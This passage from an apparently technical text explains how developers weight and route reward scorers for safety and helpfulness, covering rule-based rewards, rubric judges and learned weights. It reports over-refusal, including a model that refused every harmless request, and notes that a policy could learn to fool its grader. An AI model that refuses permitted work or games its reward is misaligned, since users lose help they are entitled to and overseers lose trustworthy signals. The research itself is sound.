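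### Weights that change with the prompt

Soft routing avoids the sudden switch. Suppose a classifier gives a probability $q$ that the prompt is risky, and the reward is

$$R=q\,\mathrm{logit}(s)+(1-q)\,h$$

where $s$ is the response's probability of being safe and $h$ is its raw helpfulness score. In the running example, A ranks first if $q$ is below 0.25, C ranks first between 0.25 and 0.59, and B ranks first above 0.59. Hard routing without the safety net corresponds to a $q$ of exactly 0 or 1, so the overview could never win.

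Soft routing only works if the classifier's probabilities reflect real uncertainty. An overconfident classifier gives nearly every prompt a probability close to 0 or 1, which turns soft routing into hard routing. A developer can also train a small network to set the weights for each prompt.

### Reward set-ups in laboratories' reports

Recent technical reports sort prompts mainly by how easily their answers can be checked. DeepSeek's R1 already did this in 2025, using code to check answers in mathematics and programming and reward models to score responses to general requests.

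*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and tests for easily checked tasks but drops the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. On other tasks, a *generative reward model*, which writes out its judgment, scores responses using rubrics. The policy itself is this reward model, and the developers use reinforcement learning to improve both its judgments and its responses. They say this needs only a small set of human annotations.

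*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides the checkable prompts further. Ordinary code checks logic, instruction following and programming, while a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. In a 450-step training test, using the model gave results 2.0% better on average than using a standard program for checking mathematics. When a prompt has no correct answer, a generative reward model compares the response with a fixed reference. In search tasks, the response gets a score for finding the right entities, and a rubric judge grades research reports.

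*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) divides prompts in a similar way for a model that handles images. When the task is to point at or outline an object, the reward rises as the answer gets closer to the true position. Another language model checks answers to general visual questions, and a model that compares pairs scores open-ended responses.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training stage that uses only prompts whose answers code can check, to keep a reward model's noise from dominating training. This stage therefore can't teach anything that requires judgment, such as how to decline a request politely.

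The most detailed of these accounts is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its models learn to carry out long tasks with software tools, and each domain has its own graders:

- **Programming:** automated tests decide whether the solution works, and another model compares the quality of working solutions.
- **Office work:** each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria. Code checks facts such as database values, and a language model judges open-ended content.
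- **Visual design:** a rubric covers basic quality, and a judge then compares all the designs in the group. For copying an existing image, the main score is similarity to the original.
- **Cybersecurity:** the model has to write an input that triggers a known bug. Code checks that the program crashes with the right type of error in the right place. The developers rejected language-model judges here because they gave different verdicts on the same input.

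Xiaomi also routes programming tasks by difficulty. On tasks the model usually solves, all 16 responses may pass the tests, which gives the model nothing to learn from under GRPO. For these tasks, Xiaomi therefore multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for how the model worked. A failed solution still gets zero, but working solutions get different rewards.

On the remaining programming tasks, a judge ranks the working solutions and shifts some of the positive advantage towards the better ones. Suppose two of four responses pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the judge gives the two working solutions quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33. Their total stays the same and the failures keep their −0.5, so the policy learns more from the better solution while avoiding failures as strongly as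 before. In practice, Xiaomi caps the adjustment.

The table summarizes the scorers for each kind of prompt.

| Model or report | Code checks | A model checks against an answer | A model judges quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, programs | | Helpfulness and safety of general requests |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Easily checked tasks | | Other tasks, with rubrics |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, instructions, programs | Science and mathematics, search | Open-ended requests, research reports |
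| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | Positions in images | General visual questions | Open-ended requests |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | All prompts | | |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Programs, bugs, some office criteria, image similarity | | Working programs, other office criteria, design |

Safety gets little attention in the newer accounts. The description of DeepSeek-V4's reward design doesn't mention a safety scorer, and Xiaomi's list of training tasks has no category for harmful requests. The developers may have handled safety at another stage, but a reader can't tell how they weighed it against helpfulness. Shan and Shao also find that laboratories often only partially document their use of rubrics. They count Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria. For GLM-5, the criteria for chat and role-play data include creativity and consistency over long conversations.

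DeepSeek and Xiaomi both use versions of their own models as graders, which can be risky. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with various language models as judges. On difficult medical questions, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B agreed with three leading models about equally well, each with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training Qwen3-8B with Gemma as the judge raised its score to 0.34, but training it with itself as the judge left it worse than before. DeepSeek's model is much larger and is also trained to judge, so it may not have this problem.

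The study also suggests that developers should test a judge on each type of prompt. Using the cheapest acceptable judge instead of the best one lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on the mixed set of medical questions.

### A specification for each prompt

A label such as "writing" can't tell the judge that one user wants exactly 200 words and another wants a rhyme. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* addresses this by preparing the scoring rules for each prompt in advance:

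1. A small classifier labels the type of task, or chooses a general category if it is unsure. The label only guides the writing of the rubric.
2. GPT-5 reads the prompt and writes a weighted rubric.
3. Another model extracts requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and writes a program for each.
4. During training, a judge gives each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0 and separately rates the whole response out of 10. The programs run their checks.

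Everything in the first three steps depends on the prompt alone, so all responses to a prompt face the same criteria, and the developer can reuse them in later runs. With a rubric score $s_r$, an overall rating $s_g$ and a share of passed checks $s_c$, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha} & \text{if the prompt has programmatic checks}\\[2mm] \dfrac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

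At $\alpha=1$, each available score counts equally. During reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ falls steadily, so the overall rating matters less as responses improve.

The formula gives a smaller penalty for breaking a requirement when the prompt has more of them. At $\alpha=1$, the penalty is a third of a point for breaking the only checkable requirement and a fifteenth of a point for breaking one of five. A user who asks for one thing may well care about it more, but the formula doesn't account for how important a requirement is.

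The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different versions of the reward and kept everything else the same. IFEval and IFBench test how well a model follows instructions that code can check, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Existing reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
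| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The reward model did slightly better than the rubric on writing but lowered the score on IFEval. This supports using different scorers for writing quality and checkable instructions. Adding code checks helped mainly on the two benchmarks that use similar checks. With the full reward, the average over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points across four models.

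Rubrics written this way are weak on safety. On the safety part of RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scorer picks the right response, the rubric alone scored 84.1, the overall rating alone scored 90.5, and the two combined scored 92.2. A rubric derived from a request may focus on how to fulfil it, even when the right response is to decline part of it.

In the running example, the working steps (A) score 7 out of 10 on the rubric and the overview (C) scores 6. If the specification also had a yes-or-no safety criterion worth half the total weight, A would get 0.35, B 0.65 and C 0.80. The criterion has to be in the specification before training, because the judge won't add it after seeing a dangerous answer. The paper also acknowledges that its fixed formula doesn't resolve severe disagreement between the scorers, which occurs when a helpful answer is dangerous.

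The method depends on a strong model to write the rubrics. When the researchers used a large open model instead of GPT-5 to write them, the full reward's overall score on RewardBench v2 fell only from 85.1 to 84.5. They did not repeat the training with the new rubrics.

### Wrong labels and mixed prompts

False alarms are as much of a problem when labelling prompts as when scoring responses. If 5% of prompts are risky, and the classifier tags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones as risky, about half of the tagged prompts are harmless. Under hard routing, only safety counts on tagged prompts, so a refusal to answer a baking question can score higher than a good recipe because the refusal's safety probability is 0.01 higher.

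The classifier may also label prompts inconsistently, tagging some wordings of a question about keyless theft but not others. With the advantages in the Llama 2 table, training favours the refusal on average if the classifier tags more than about 67% of all the wordings, and the overview if it tags fewer. The policy may also learn the classifier's mistakes, refusing the wordings that usually get the tag and answering the others.

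A missed tag is more serious if the backup check also misses the unsafe response. If the classifier misses 10% of risky prompts and the threshold misses 45% of unsafe responses, 4.5% of unsafe responses would be left to the helpfulness model, assuming the errors are independent. But a request that looks harmless may cause both checks to fail, so the share could be higher. In the SEA-SafeguardBench tests, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all harmful responses to harmless prompts, so it would be almost useless as a backup for untagged prompts.

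Some prompts belong to several types. A request to explain keyless car theft in exactly three bullet points needs a program to count the bullets, a judge to check accuracy and a classifier to score safety. If hard routing sends the prompt only to the counting program, any three bullet points earn full marks, even working instructions for stealing a car. Allowing several labels per prompt solves this, but the developer must then choose again whether to add the scores, multiply them or set limits. Meta's CGPO handled this by giving each task a reward model and a set of judges that every response had to pass.

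### When training on one type changes behavior on another

Routing prompts to different scorers separates the rewards, but every update changes the same model. A model that gets high rewards for refusing tagged questions may start refusing similar untagged ones. Training corrects this only if the prompt mix includes such untagged questions and their scorers reward answering them.

Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks carry the opposite risk. They reward the model only for triggering the bug, so it learns to produce inputs that a safety classifier might flag in a chat. This skill has legitimate uses, but the model can't learn from that reward when to withhold it, so it also needs separate training on harmful requests.

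The effects of training on one type of prompt can also spread to others in harmless or useful ways. Training with the prompt-level specifications covered writing, instruction following and decision support, with no prompts aimed at mathematics or science. Qwen3-30B's scores on three reasoning benchmarks each changed by less than one point. GLM-4.7-Flash improved on all three, including by 7.1 points on a set of difficult science questions. Xiaomi found that programming skills carried over to new *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The average success rate on three harnesses not used in training rose from about 50% to 66%.

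DeepSeek limits unwanted spreading by training separate specialists. Each one learns from the prompts and rewards of a single domain, and the developers then combine more than ten of them into one model. The new model writes its own responses, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

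This replaced the stage in which DeepSeek's previous model trained on all types of prompt together. The final model learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the programming specialist, so the developer never has to put the specialists' rewards on a common scale. The developer still has to choose each weight $w_i$, usually according to how important it considers that specialist. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this method practically avoids the performance loss common in mixed training, but the paper's description of the method doesn't include a comparison.

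Xiaomi trains on mixed prompts first and combines specialists afterwards. In areas where reliable rewards are hard to design, such as scientific research and long game-development projects, it uses teachers that learned from example solutions instead of rewards. Each of these prompts still goes to a suitable teacher, but the developers don't need a scorer for it.

### Shares of the prompt mix as hidden weights

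A developer who routes prompts no longer has to decide how many points of helpfulness offset a point of safety in a single response. Instead, the mix of prompts sets the trade-off. GRPO standardizes scores within each group, so if 5% of the prompts have safety scores, safety affects at most 5% of the comparisons, however large those scores are.

Safety's real share can be much smaller, because many safety groups may have equal rewards and therefore not affect training. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts have a yes-or-no safety score and the policy breaks the rules 1% of the time. With 16 responses per prompt, each safety group has a 15% chance of being mixed, as calculated earlier, so about 7 of the 50 are useful. If 60% of the other 950 groups are useful, safety accounts for 1.3% of the useful groups instead of 5%.

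Xiaomi's developers set the shares explicitly: 68% programming, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following information in the prompt. A training step uses 1,568 prompts, so about 63 of them are cybersecurity tasks. To keep these shares after discarding groups with equal outcomes, the developers estimate how many groups of type $i$ they have to generate:

$$m_i=\frac{B_i}{r_i}$$

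Here $B_i$ is the number of groups they want to train on and $r_i$ is the fraction they usually keep. If only one cybersecurity group in five were useful, they would need about 315 groups to keep 63.

The speed and length of responses can also shift the balance. Across 25 sources of training data, the average time per response varied by a factor of 66 and the average length by a factor of 90. Xiaomi's system collects responses as they finish, so quick tasks would fill the batch if the developers did not run more of the slow ones in parallel. They also average the training loss by prompt. If they averaged it over all tokens, a prompt with responses 90 times as long would have 90 times the influence.

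Keeping a fixed share has a drawback for safety prompts. As the policy commits fewer real violations, a larger proportion of the groups with mixed safety verdicts contain false alarms instead. Generating extra prompts to fill the quota would then give the classifier's mistakes a larger share of the safety training.

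## Fitting the weights to a small set of human judgments

A developer can calculate the weights from human judgments instead of choosing them by hand. People compare some responses, and the developer finds the weights that best reproduce their choices, leaving the scorers unchanged. A few hundred comparisons may be enough for a weighted sum of five scores, because it has only five adjustable numbers. DeepSeek needed 66,000 comparisons to train its helpfulness model.

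### Logistic and hinge losses

Each judgment names a better response $y_+$ and a worse response $y_-$ to the same prompt. For a weighted sum $R_w(x,y)=\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)$, the gap between them is

$$g=R_w(x,y_+)-R_w(x,y_-)$$

Two losses are common, and the developer averages either one over all the judgments:

$$\text{logistic: } \log\big(1+e^{-g}\big)\qquad\qquad \text{hinge: } \max(0,\,1-g)$$

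The logistic loss is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, except that only the weights can change. It uses the gap to predict how often people will prefer the better response, so disagreement between annotators affects the fit. If 80% of people prefer one response, the best-fitting gap for that pair is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. The hinge loss is zero for any gap of at least 1, so widening the gap further doesn't improve the fit.

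If all the weights are free and the judgments never contradict each other, doubling every weight always lowers the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit. Developers prevent this by penalizing large weights or by holding one of them constant. Scaling all the weights together has no effect under GRPO, which depends only on their ratios.

### How loosely a few comparisons fix a weight

Suppose the reward in the keyless-entry example is the helpfulness score plus $w$ times the safety probability. An annotator ranks the protective overview (C) first, the flat refusal (B) second and the working steps (A) last. The gaps are:

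- C over B: $3.5-0.09w$, which is at least 1 if $w\le 27.8$;
- B over A: $-5+0.89w$, which is at least 1 if $w\ge 6.7$;
- C over A: $-1.5+0.8w$, which is at least 1 if $w\ge 3.1$.

Every $w$ from about 6.7 to 27.8 therefore has a hinge loss of zero. A mild penalty on large weights would select the bottom of that range, but nothing in the judgments favors it. The choice of $w$ changes the GRPO advantages used in training. At the bottom of the range, they are −0.99 for A, −0.38 for B and +1.37 for C. At the top, they are −1.41, +0.65 and +0.76, so training encourages the flat refusal (B) almost as strongly as the overview (C).

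The logistic loss has a single minimum, at about $w=11.2$, but is nearly flat around it. A standard 95% interval contains every $w$ whose total loss is within 1.92 of the minimum loss. In this example it runs from about 3.8 to 60, although the rule is only rough for three comparisons. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, one such ranking gives a standard error of about 12, and 300 independent rankings of similar responses would reduce it to about 0.7.

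The kind of comparison matters as well as the number. Without the judgment that C is better than B, the data would contain only lower limits on $w$, and the logistic fit would make $w$ as large as possible. A developer who collects only comparisons between safe and unsafe responses has this problem. Comparisons in which one response scores higher on every scorer are also nearly useless, because any positive weights predict them correctly.

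The result also depends on whose judgments the developer uses. If the annotators follow a policy that requires a refusal here, B has to beat C, so $w$ must be at least 50. No single $w$ can satisfy both policies.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues fitted a weighted sum like this in 2024 to add safety to a helpfulness reward model that had seen no requests for unsafe content. Their method works as follows:

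1. A content policy sorts requests about erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm into categories.
2. A behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for users who may harm themselves, responds to the person's emotional state before declining. The third type is to comply.
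3. The researchers break the policies down into 21 yes-or-no statements about a response, called *propositions*, such as "contains a short apology".
4. A grader, which is a language model with a written prompt and some examples, judges each proposition. Its probability of "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$.
5. Rules group the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. The probability of each class is the product of the relevant proposition probabilities, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. These are features too.

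The same trait can be good in one type of response and bad in another:

| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Feature only |
| States that the model can't help | Required | Desired | Feature only |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | Feature only |
| Answers the request in full | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
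| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

"Feature only" means that no class depends on the proposition but the fit can still give it a weight. In total there are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for complying. The reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score. It has a fixed weight of 1, which sets the scale for the others. The researchers chose the $w_i$ by minimizing the hinge loss, with a penalty on large weights. A standard laptop can do this in a couple of minutes.

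### Where the human labels went

For this method, the researchers labelled 518 responses themselves (268 for complying, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals), marking which propositions were true of each. They used these labels to revise the grader's prompts by hand until its answers were accurate, but did not use them to fit the weights.

The comparisons used to fit the weights were synthetic. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of known quality. A prompt that called for a hard refusal might get one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as judgmental language, and one response with the disallowed content. The policy determined how the four ranked, so nobody had to compare them. In tests with different numbers of prompts, about 300 per category were enough for a low error rate. This is plausible because there were about 20 weights to fit and each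 prompt supplied four responses.

This approach uses people's time efficiently. A label such as "this response contains an apology" helps to correct the grader on every future response, and if the policy changes, the researchers can reorder the synthetic responses without new annotation. However, the fitted weights can only be as good as the written policy, because the researchers can't tell from the comparisons whether people would prefer a response that the policy ranks low.

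The error rate is the share of comparisons in which a flawed response gets a higher reward than the ideal one. The table shows how it depends on the size of the grader, in percent:

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.78 | 5.18 | 23.23 | 32.67 |
| Small | 68.05 | 0.85 | 3.54 | 17.33 |
| Medium | 74.84 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 5.43 |
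| Large | 93.63 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 1.52 |

The smallest grader was wrong on more than half of the propositions, yet the reward built on it ranked about 95% of the hard-refusal comparisons correctly. This is probably because the fit uses the grader's probabilities instead of its final verdicts. A grader that always answers "yes" may still give "yes" a higher probability when the proposition is true, and the fit can give a negative weight to a feature that tends to be higher for worse responses.

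These error rates may be too low. The researchers used the grader, along with other filters, to check that each synthetic response had the intended traits, and replaced those that didn't. Responses that the grader misjudged were therefore less likely to end up in the data.

### The trained models

Mu and colleagues trained models with PPO and compared three sources of reward: the helpfulness model alone, a reward model that had also learned from human safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model plus the fitted rules. The human comparisons came from annotators who knew the policies well and rated four responses to each of the same safety prompts from 1 to 7.

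The table gives the results for their largest models, which were comparable in size to GPT-4. Researchers on the team judged safety and over-refusal on 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. For the last column, Llama Guard 2 classified responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations.

| Reward | Safe (%) | Not over-refusing (%) | F1 | Safe according to Llama Guard 2 (%) |
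|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| With fitted rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

The rules gave the best balance, but the F1 score makes the helpfulness-only model look better than it was. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal, and the gap between 97.1 and 95.8 is not much larger than its uncertainty. The rules made a much clearer difference on the prompts from real conversations. The model trained on human comparisons was the safest, so a developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals might prefer it.

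The researchers also ran an automatic evaluation using the same propositions as the training reward. The model with fitted rules had an F1 score of 94.4, compared with 91.1 for the model trained on human comparisons and 92.1 for the helpfulness-only model. The evaluation used different prompts and converted the probabilities to yes or no, but a policy that had learned to fool the grader could still score well. The human ratings and Llama Guard are therefore better evidence. They also show that the model with fitted rules was safer than the helpfulness-only model and refused harmless requests less often than the one trained on human comparisons.

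The first model trained on the human comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for such requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The same thing happens to $w$ in the running example when no comparison shows that refusing can be worse. The researchers added refusals to the harmless prompts by hand and trained again, and the results above are for the corrected model.

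A smaller experiment reduced the human data to 518 responses, the same number as were labelled for the rules. The medium-sized model's F1 score fell from 85.7 to 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the rules. This comparison is only approximate because the two datasets had different annotators.

### Prompt mix and hand-set weights

The balance between safety and helpfulness depends on the mix of training prompts as well as the fitted weights. Increasing the share of safety-related prompts made the model safer but slightly more likely to over-refuse. Changing the ratio of prompts that called for a hard refusal to prompts that called for an answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and avoiding over-refusal. Mu and colleagues initially used about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as harmless prompts, and the style of the soft refusals was poor. Raising the two to about equal numbers improved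 the style without worsening the other safety measures.

A larger grader mainly reduced over-refusal, while safety stayed about the same. Removing the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts slightly increased over-refusal, so the score still helped where the rules applied.

The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the five classes evenly spaced weights, from +1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed content, with illogical and unacceptable responses both at −⅓. In another run, they multiplied these weights by ten.

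| Weights (medium-sized model) | F1 | Refusals in the ideal style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.1 | 76.7 |
| By hand | 93.1 | 2.9 |
| By hand, times ten | 92.9 | 67.5 |

The differences in F1 are about as large as the margins of error, so the fit did not clearly improve the balance between safety and over-refusal, but it did improve style. The helpfulness score probably outweighed the smaller hand-set weights, so the model got little extra reward for refusing politely rather than clumsily. Much of the benefit of fitting therefore came from finding the right size for the weights. A developer could also find it by trying a few multiples of the hand-set weights, but each would require a full training run, whereas fitting takes minutes.

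### Weights that depend on the prompt

The rules give each type of response its own features. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead trains a *gating network* to set the weights for each prompt, which amounts to soft routing with learned weights. Its reward model, ArmoRM, scores a response on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The gating network takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

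Most of the 19 scores rise with the length of the response, and non-negative weights can't cancel this bias. The developers therefore adjust each score $r_i$ before weighting it:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with the verbosity score in a reference dataset. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gating network with the logistic loss, multiplying the reward by an adjustable factor $\beta$ that starts at 100.

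The factor is necessary because ArmoRM's scores lie close together. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measured average gaps between good and bad responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for another reward model, Skywork. Without $\beta$, a gap of 0.1 would give the higher-scoring response only a 52.5% predicted chance of being preferred, however clear the difference was to people. A developer also can't copy fitted weights from one set of scorers to another, because scorers' scales can differ this much. With equal weights, ArmoRM would have only about a hundredth of Skywork's influence on the sum.

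On the original version of RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model based on the same Llama-3 8B. Its lead was largest on reasoning and difficult chat questions, and on safety it scored 92.2, compared with 87.8 for the Bradley–Terry model. These gains can't all come from the gating network, because ArmoRM had also learned from detailed ratings of each quality.

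The gating network also has too many parameters for a few hundred human judgments to determine. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about six million parameters, and its developers trained it on ten datasets of comparisons.

### Weights from a search on a benchmark

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a simpler reward model from NVIDIA that predicts human ratings of five attributes. They collected ratings from 0 to 4 for 21,362 responses, with at least three annotators per response. To combine the predicted ratings, they searched for good fixed weights. The search for the smaller model gave all five of these:

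| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.30 (probably) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

(The paper prints the first Nemotron weight as "0, 3".) The negative weight on verbosity reduces the reward for length, so the model needs no separate correction like ArmoRM's. When training policies, the researchers used only the first three weights of the 70B model, leaving out complexity and verbosity.

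The weight search appears to have used RewardBench itself, the benchmark on which the 70B model then scored 88.8 and the 340B model 92.0. Some of that accuracy may therefore come from fitting the weights to the test. The effect is probably small, since there are only five weights for 2,985 comparisons, but these scores don't show how well the weights would work on new comparisons.

The larger model's helpfulness weight is less than half the smaller model's, but helpfulness doesn't necessarily matter less in the larger model, because many different pairs of helpfulness and correctness weights give nearly the same ranking. In the human ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so responses rarely differ much on one without differing on the other. Moving 0.3 of the weight from helpfulness to correctness typically changes a response's total by about 0.13 points, while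 the two terms together vary by about 1.8 points.

The quality of the human ratings also limits the fit. Wang, Dong and colleagues initially found poor agreement between annotators on helpfulness, with a kappa of 0.465 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They raised it to 0.791 by clarifying the instructions, adding annotators for disputed responses and filtering heavily, and in the end they excluded about half of all the ratings. But filtering this heavily may remove the most difficult trade-offs, because people are likely to disagree about those.

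### Weights from rating entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose a way to set weights without fitting them to preferences. They had a language model rate responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as whether a response avoids discrimination. For each rule they calculated the *entropy* of its ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over many values and low when most are the same. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate at picking the response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset. The correlation was also strong on another dataset, with a smaller rating model and with 20 rules.

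Their method, ENCORE, therefore gives rule $k$ a weight that falls with its entropy $H_k$:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=2$$

The resulting weights don't differ very much. If the judge uses eleven different ratings, entropy can't exceed 2.4, so the largest weight is at most 3.3 times the smallest.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared several sets of weights for the same ten-output reward model on RewardBench's safety tasks:

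| Weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4 |
| Random | 84.2 |
| Equal | 85.5 |
| Gating network | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 |

This comparison shows the effect of the weights better than ArmoRM's does, because every row uses the same reward model. The gating network was only half a point more accurate than equal weights. ENCORE was 3 points more accurate than equal weights, but most of that gain came from one of the five tasks, where it scored 91.9% against 79.4%. On the other four tasks, ENCORE and equal weights differed by at most 2 points.

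The theoretical argument for ENCORE is weaker than the correlation. The paper proves that a rule no better than guessing gets almost no weight under the logistic loss, and then equates high entropy with guessing. But a rule's ratings could be spread evenly over the upper half of the scale for good responses and over the lower half for bad ones. That rule would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy.

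The opposite failure is also possible, because a rule on which every response scores 1 has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish between any two responses. The paper describes this as unlikely with a capable judge. But safety rules normally come close to it, since most responses to ordinary prompts break none of them. A rule that 1% of responses break would get a higher weight than one that half of them break. That may be what the developer wants for serious harms, but it has no obvious justification for other rules.

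### Fitting several judges

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of ten rubric judges, each rating a different quality, and fitted the combination to overall ratings of 2,000 responses. They kept 20% of the data for testing. The ratings came from language models playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the results show how well a fit can recover simulated preferences rather than real ones.

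They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the combination explains:

| Combination | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| A separate curve for each judge, added together | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The average did much better than the best single judge, and the more flexible fits did somewhat better than the average. Sprejer and colleagues describe the linear regression as a straight line fitted to the average score. If so, more than half of the neural network's lead over the plain average came from correcting the scale and offset. That correction doesn't change which response ranks higher and would have no effect under GRPO.

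The neural network did no better than the added curves, whose shapes a developer can inspect. Fitting to general ratings can make a safety judge look unimportant. In the fitted curves, the harmlessness judge was among the three that contributed least to the predictions, perhaps because few of the prompts raised safety questions. If a developer removed it to save computation, they would notice the loss only when someone asked a dangerous question.

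The quality of the target mattered more than the choice of model. When the researchers averaged the ratings of all 14 characters instead of using one chosen at random, the $R^2$ of the added curves rose from 0.575 to 0.695. This is a reason to get several ratings of each response when using real annotators. Random errors in the ratings did fairly little harm to the fit, but it got worse when annotators avoided extreme scores or consistently rated too high or too low. Asking annotators to compare responses avoids much of this problem, because someone who rates everything too high can still rank the responses correctly.

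Averaging judges doesn't always help. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three human experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, while a majority vote of three language-model judges agreed on only 69.2%. The test had 100 samples, and the vote's margin of error was over 9 points. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, a vote of eight judges did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

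One likely reason for the difference is that those judges all answered the same question, so they tended to make the same mistakes, whereas each judge in Sprejer's experiment measured something different. When judges share an error, no positive weights can remove it. In that case, human judgments are more useful for training one of the judges than for weighting them all.

### Checking a fit

The simplest check is to hold out some comparisons and count how many the fitted reward ranks correctly. All the comparisons for one prompt should be on the same side of the split, or the test will contain responses already used in the fit.

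A small test set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 200 comparisons and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points. A developer can compare two sets of weights more precisely by looking only at the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 200 and the fitted weights are right on 13. That is a lead of 3 points in accuracy, but tossing a coin would get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13% of the time.

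Intervals for the weights are just as important. To estimate them, the developer can draw prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, refit the weights, and repeat this several hundred times. If the safety weight ranges from 7 to 28 across the refits, training could encourage or discourage refusals depending on which prompts were drawn, based on the advantages in the running example. If two weights vary widely but their sum hardly changes, the scorers are probably measuring nearly the same thing, as with helpfulness and correctness. Averaging those scorers or penalizing large weights makes the result more stable.

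The correct sign of some weights is also known before fitting. A small or unbalanced sample can produce a negative weight on safety, for example if most of the prompts are harmless and people preferred longer answers, which the classifier rated slightly less safe. Training on that reward would favour dangerous answers wherever the other scores did not outweigh the safety term. Forcing the safety weight to be at least zero prevents this, though a weight of exactly zero suggests that the data contain little information about safety. Weights on verbosity, or on propositions that describe a fault, should be allowed to be negative.

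Equal weights on standardized scores are a useful baseline because they need no human data and are hard to beat. They came within half a point of the gating network in ENCORE's comparison, and the evenly spaced weights in OpenAI's experiment nearly matched the fitted ones on F1. If a fit can't clearly beat this baseline on new comparisons, its weights may reflect noise more than preferences.

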